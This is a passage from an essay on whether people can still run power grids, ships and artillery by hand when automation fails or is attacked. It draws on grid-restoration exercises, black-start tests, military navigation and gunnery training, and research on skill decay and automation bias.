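The most realistic public test of restarting a grid under cyberattack took place on Plum Island, a government-owned island off Long Island, New York. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used the island for RADICS, a programme that ran until 2020 and developed tools for restoring power while an attacker is still in the network. They included an emergency communications network, ways to check the state of the grid without relying on the utility's own systems, and software to find out what an intruder had done to substation devices.

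In a week-long exercise in November 2018, utility staff and researchers had to restart a small isolated grid that, in the scenario, had been without power for weeks. Working with real generators and substation equipment, they had to start the generators, energise a path through the substations and keep power flowing to a building that the organisers had declared vital. Another team attacked them throughout. The crews got power to the building, but press accounts describe attacks that undid their progress and forced them to restore sections again.

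This exercise is much better evidence than a written plan because workers energised real lines while someone tried to stop them. It also tested recovery without a live transmission grid to draw on, which the Ukrainian crews had in 2015. But the island had only a handful of substations within a short drive, and the engineers who had built the recovery tools were there to help. The public accounts also describe the tools and the scene in more detail than the results. They don't include how much longer the crews would have needed without the new tools, which would be the most useful number for an ordinary utility.

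The Baltic states have tested isolation on a much larger scale. On 22 April 2023, Lithuania disconnected its grid from its neighbours and ran it alone for about ten hours. In February 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Russian-controlled grid and ran their joint grid in isolation for about a day before connecting to the rest of Europe. Customers kept their power throughout both tests. The tests show that a small grid can run without its neighbours, but the operators had prepared for years and their control systems were working, so the tests don't show that people can run a grid without computers.

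### What black-start tests miss

Routine tests check that a black-start generator can start without power from the grid, and some utilities also energise the lines to the next power station. Engineers have also used newer equipment for black starts. In 2017 a battery in California's Imperial Valley started a gas turbine, and in 2020 the Dersalloch wind farm in Scotland restored power to a section of dead grid. Both depend on power electronics, so a utility that replaces an old diesel or hydro station with a battery or wind farm loses a restart method that staff could partly carry out by hand.

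The owner usually chooses the day of a test. During the freeze of February 2021, when the Texas grid came within minutes of collapse, nine of its 13 main black-start generators were out of action at some point, according to The Wall Street Journal. If each generator had independently had a 3% chance of being unavailable, the expected number would have been 0.4. The failures were not independent, because the same cold froze equipment and cut fuel supplies across the state. The cold also brought the grid close to needing those generators. Testing one generator in mild weather won't reveal this kind of common-mode failure.

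### GridEx

Every two years NERC runs GridEx, the largest grid security exercise in North America. About 250 organisations took part in 2023, and the eighth exercise followed in November 2025. Over two days, utilities receive messages about imaginary cyberattacks, sabotage and failed communications, and staff work out what they would do and whom they would call, without opening any real breakers. Executives and government officials discuss a separate scenario.

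GridEx is good at exposing weaknesses between organisations, such as an out-of-date phone number or two agencies that each expect the other to act. Several of its reports have recommended stronger backup communications, which is consistent with what utilities told FERC. GridEx can't show whether a lineman can close a particular breaker in the dark or whether 40 crews can keep an accurate paper map for a week. Each utility's own planners also adapt the scenario, and they have little reason to choose one that would embarrass their colleagues.

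### Sextants, firing tables and jamming

Armed forces still teach some ways of working without electronics. The US Naval Academy dropped its celestial navigation course in the late 1990s and resumed teaching the subject in 2015, largely because of concern that an enemy could disable GPS. A navigator uses a sextant to measure the angle of the sun or a star above the horizon, then works out the ship's position from the exact time and printed tables. An error of one sixtieth of a degree in the angle moves the result by one nautical mile, or 1.85 km. A clock error of four seconds can have the same effect, because the Earth turns one sixtieth of a degree in that time.

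In clear weather, a practised navigator can get within a mile or two of the true position. This is accurate enough to cross an ocean, but not to enter a harbour or give a missile its starting position. The revived course took only a few hours, which is enough to learn the method but probably not to become quick at it on a moving deck.

American artillery schools still teach gunnery with charts, printed tables and special slide rules. Gunners divide a circle into 6,400 mils, so at a range of 15 km an error of one mil moves the shell sideways by

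2π · 15,000 m / 6,400 ≈ 15 m

A crew that makes a three-mil error on a paper chart misses by about 44 m, close enough for an unguided 155 mm shell to do damage.

There is some evidence that gunnery suffers without practice. In the 2008 paper *The King and I*, three American colonels who had commanded brigades warned that the artillery had lost much of its proficiency because its soldiers had spent years in Iraq on patrols and other duties. They blamed the change of duties, not computers, and relied on their professional judgment rather than a comparison of test scores over time.

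After its 2017 collisions, the US Navy tested 164 junior officers on ship handling, mostly in simulators, and published the results. It had no concerns about 27 of the officers, some concerns about 108 and significant concerns about 29. Many knew the rules for avoiding a collision but had trouble applying them. A single test can't show whether earlier officers were better, and this one covered basic seamanship rather than the use of backup steering.

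Training under jamming is harder for outsiders to judge. At the US Army's National Training Center in California, visiting brigades fight an opposing force that can jam their radios and GPS. The exercise tests the whole unit, including whether its staff remember the backup frequency and can read a paper map. The army generally keeps the scores internal, and no public series of results shows whether soldiers are getting better or worse at fighting without electronics.

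### Short tasks and planned emergencies

Laboratory experiments and exercises have almost opposite weaknesses. In a laboratory, researchers can make the automation fail without warning, repeat the failure with hundreds of people and compare them with a group that had no automation. But participants usually work alone for an hour or two on a task they have just learned, and nothing bad happens if they get it wrong. It is also difficult to reproduce the years of boredom that worried Bainbridge in such a short session.

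Exercises use real organisations, with experienced staff and sometimes real equipment, but those taking part know the date, so managers can put their best people on shift, charge the radios and cancel leave. Exercises are also rare. A utility that holds a full exercise every two years will have five results after a decade. Even if all five succeed, the plan's true failure rate could be as high as 45%, because a plan with that failure rate has about a one in 20 chance of succeeding five times in a row.

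An unannounced drill would avoid part of the problem. A control room could turn off one shift's SCADA screens during a quiet hour while a second team watched working ones. This would test fairly well how operators handle the surprise and the first few phone calls. I'm less sure it would show how they cope with fatigue on the fourth day, and no utility is likely to run a drill that long.

### Can training solve the problem?

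The obvious reply to Bainbridge is that people can practise in a simulator, and some cases are encouraging. Kim Campbell, who flew the damaged A-10 home from Baghdad, has said that she had practised flying by cables and rods only once. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and turned off various automatic systems. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a moving map or recognising that an instrument had failed.

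Research on skill loss in general supports this. A 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that after more than a year without practice, people performed 1.4 standard deviations worse than they had right after training. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee would do worse than about 92% of freshly trained people. People lost more skill at mental tasks than at physical ones.

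For a grid, this suggests that a control-room operator will forget how to track five electrical islands on paper sooner than a worker will forget how to turn a breaker's handle. However, control-room staff in North America have to train for restoration every year.

Training content matters as well as frequency. In the second experiment in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, a failure of the aid changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice did. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Instructors can therefore let trainees see the automation fail. But Bainbridge warns against staging extra failures on the working system, because operators would then stop trusting it.

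Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems instead of fixed responses. Training fast manual reactions also requires an expensive, realistic simulator, though a crude one is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process. Practice can't make up for a bad display either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes from a case study of aviation that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among users as highly trained as pilots.

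Bainbridge's simplest proposal is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. A utility could come close by having crews do some planned switching on site, with instructions by radio and a paper map, and using SCADA to check the result. The example utility needs 280 people to run its substations by hand. Giving each of them two days of practice a year would take 560 working days, about what two or three full-time employees work in a year. Missile crews can't practise on real attacks, so they depend on simulators, which need to include friendly aircraft that look like missiles.
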